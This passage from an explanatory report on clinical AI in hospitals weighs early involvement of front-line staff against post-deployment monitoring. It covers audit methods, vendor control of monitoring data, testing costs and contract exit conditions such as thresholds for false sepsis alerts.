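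To find problems that the logs miss, hospitals can ask a clinician to check a random sample of signed notes against the recordings, or put known errors into a training exercise and count how many of them staff catch. They can also send an observer to the ward, as the barcode researchers did. These methods cost more than a dashboard, and there is no agreed standard for them. The open research questions listed in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, include how to measure alert fatigue and over-reliance, and which results should trigger action.

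An absence of feedback is just as hard to interpret, because it can mean that users have lost interest, as Shah and colleagues point out. A nurse who has reported the same false alarm five times and heard nothing may well not report it again, and a manager who counts reports would then see an apparent improvement. No study cited here measures how often this happens with AI. A simple precaution is to tell whoever sent a report what the hospital did about it, even if it decided to do nothing.

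The vendor may also hold the monitoring evidence. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes a division of labour in which developers track drift and system stability while hospitals check workflow safety, and warns that separate data stores may limit monitoring across organisations. This division makes sense because a developer can compare dozens of sites, but it leaves the hospital dependent on a company with a commercial reason to attribute problems to local conditions. The AI Act requires hospitals to keep logs for at least six months, but only logs under their control.

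A hospital can avoid this dependence by planning ahead. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform that runs on the hospital's own premises and doesn't export patients' data. The platform shows clinicians a model only if it has a label giving its intended use, its known failures and the date of its last check. If the vendor hosts the software, the contract needs to give the hospital a right to the data, because it may be too late to ask for one once monitoring begins.

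### Monitoring or early involvement

Involving staff early usually takes less work to find an obvious fault. The pump test in Ontario and the EHR test in Lille took about 11 and 81 hours of staff time, while the Hyperscribe rubrics took 919. Shah and colleagues' figures imply that the clinicians' time for the rubrics cost about $100 an hour, or some $92,000, on top of $25,000 for computing. The comparison is rough because Canvas was improving a product, not choosing one, and can reuse its rubrics for every later version, while a usability test usually serves one purchase. But hospitals that use AI report an average of 9.4 uses, and few could afford this much checking for each. Much cheaper monitoring, such as a monthly count of false alerts, is possible but finds less.

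Involving front-line staff before the purchase also allows faults to be found earlier. A nurse who finds a fault then can prevent it from affecting any patient, and the hospital can still choose another product. After the launch, the hospital has paid for the tool, trained its staff and perhaps removed the old system, so a fault has to be more serious before anyone will withdraw the tool. UC Davis Health did withdraw the chest sensor, but it had kept its existing monitors, which made the decision much easier.

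Staff who try a tool before purchase can spot that the clinic is too bright for the camera, that results take too long or that alerts will reach the wrong person. Monitoring would also find these problems, but only after weeks of wasted work. Staff can't foresee a pandemic that makes sepsis alerts jump, an update that changes the model or a slow decline in accuracy. Only monitoring can catch these changes, so a hospital with an excellent purchasing panel needs it as much as any other.

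Monitoring can make up for leaving front-line staff out of a purchase when the fault lies in something the hospital or vendor can adjust, such as a threshold, a prompt or a button. It is a poor substitute for involving them when the fault is built into the product or the building. During a five-year contract, even accurate monitoring may do no more than document that the hospital bought the wrong product.

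Staff testing and monitoring also work better together. The staff who test a tool can record how long a task takes without it, which gives the hospital a baseline. Monitoring can then show whether the panel was right. Front-line users and buyers could also agree, before anyone signs, on the results that would end the contract. For a sepsis alert, that might be three consecutive months in which more than nine in ten alerts were false. The nurses would know how many false alarms they could tolerate, the analysts would know whether they could measure the rate, and the hospital could ask the vendor to accept the condition while it still had other bidders.
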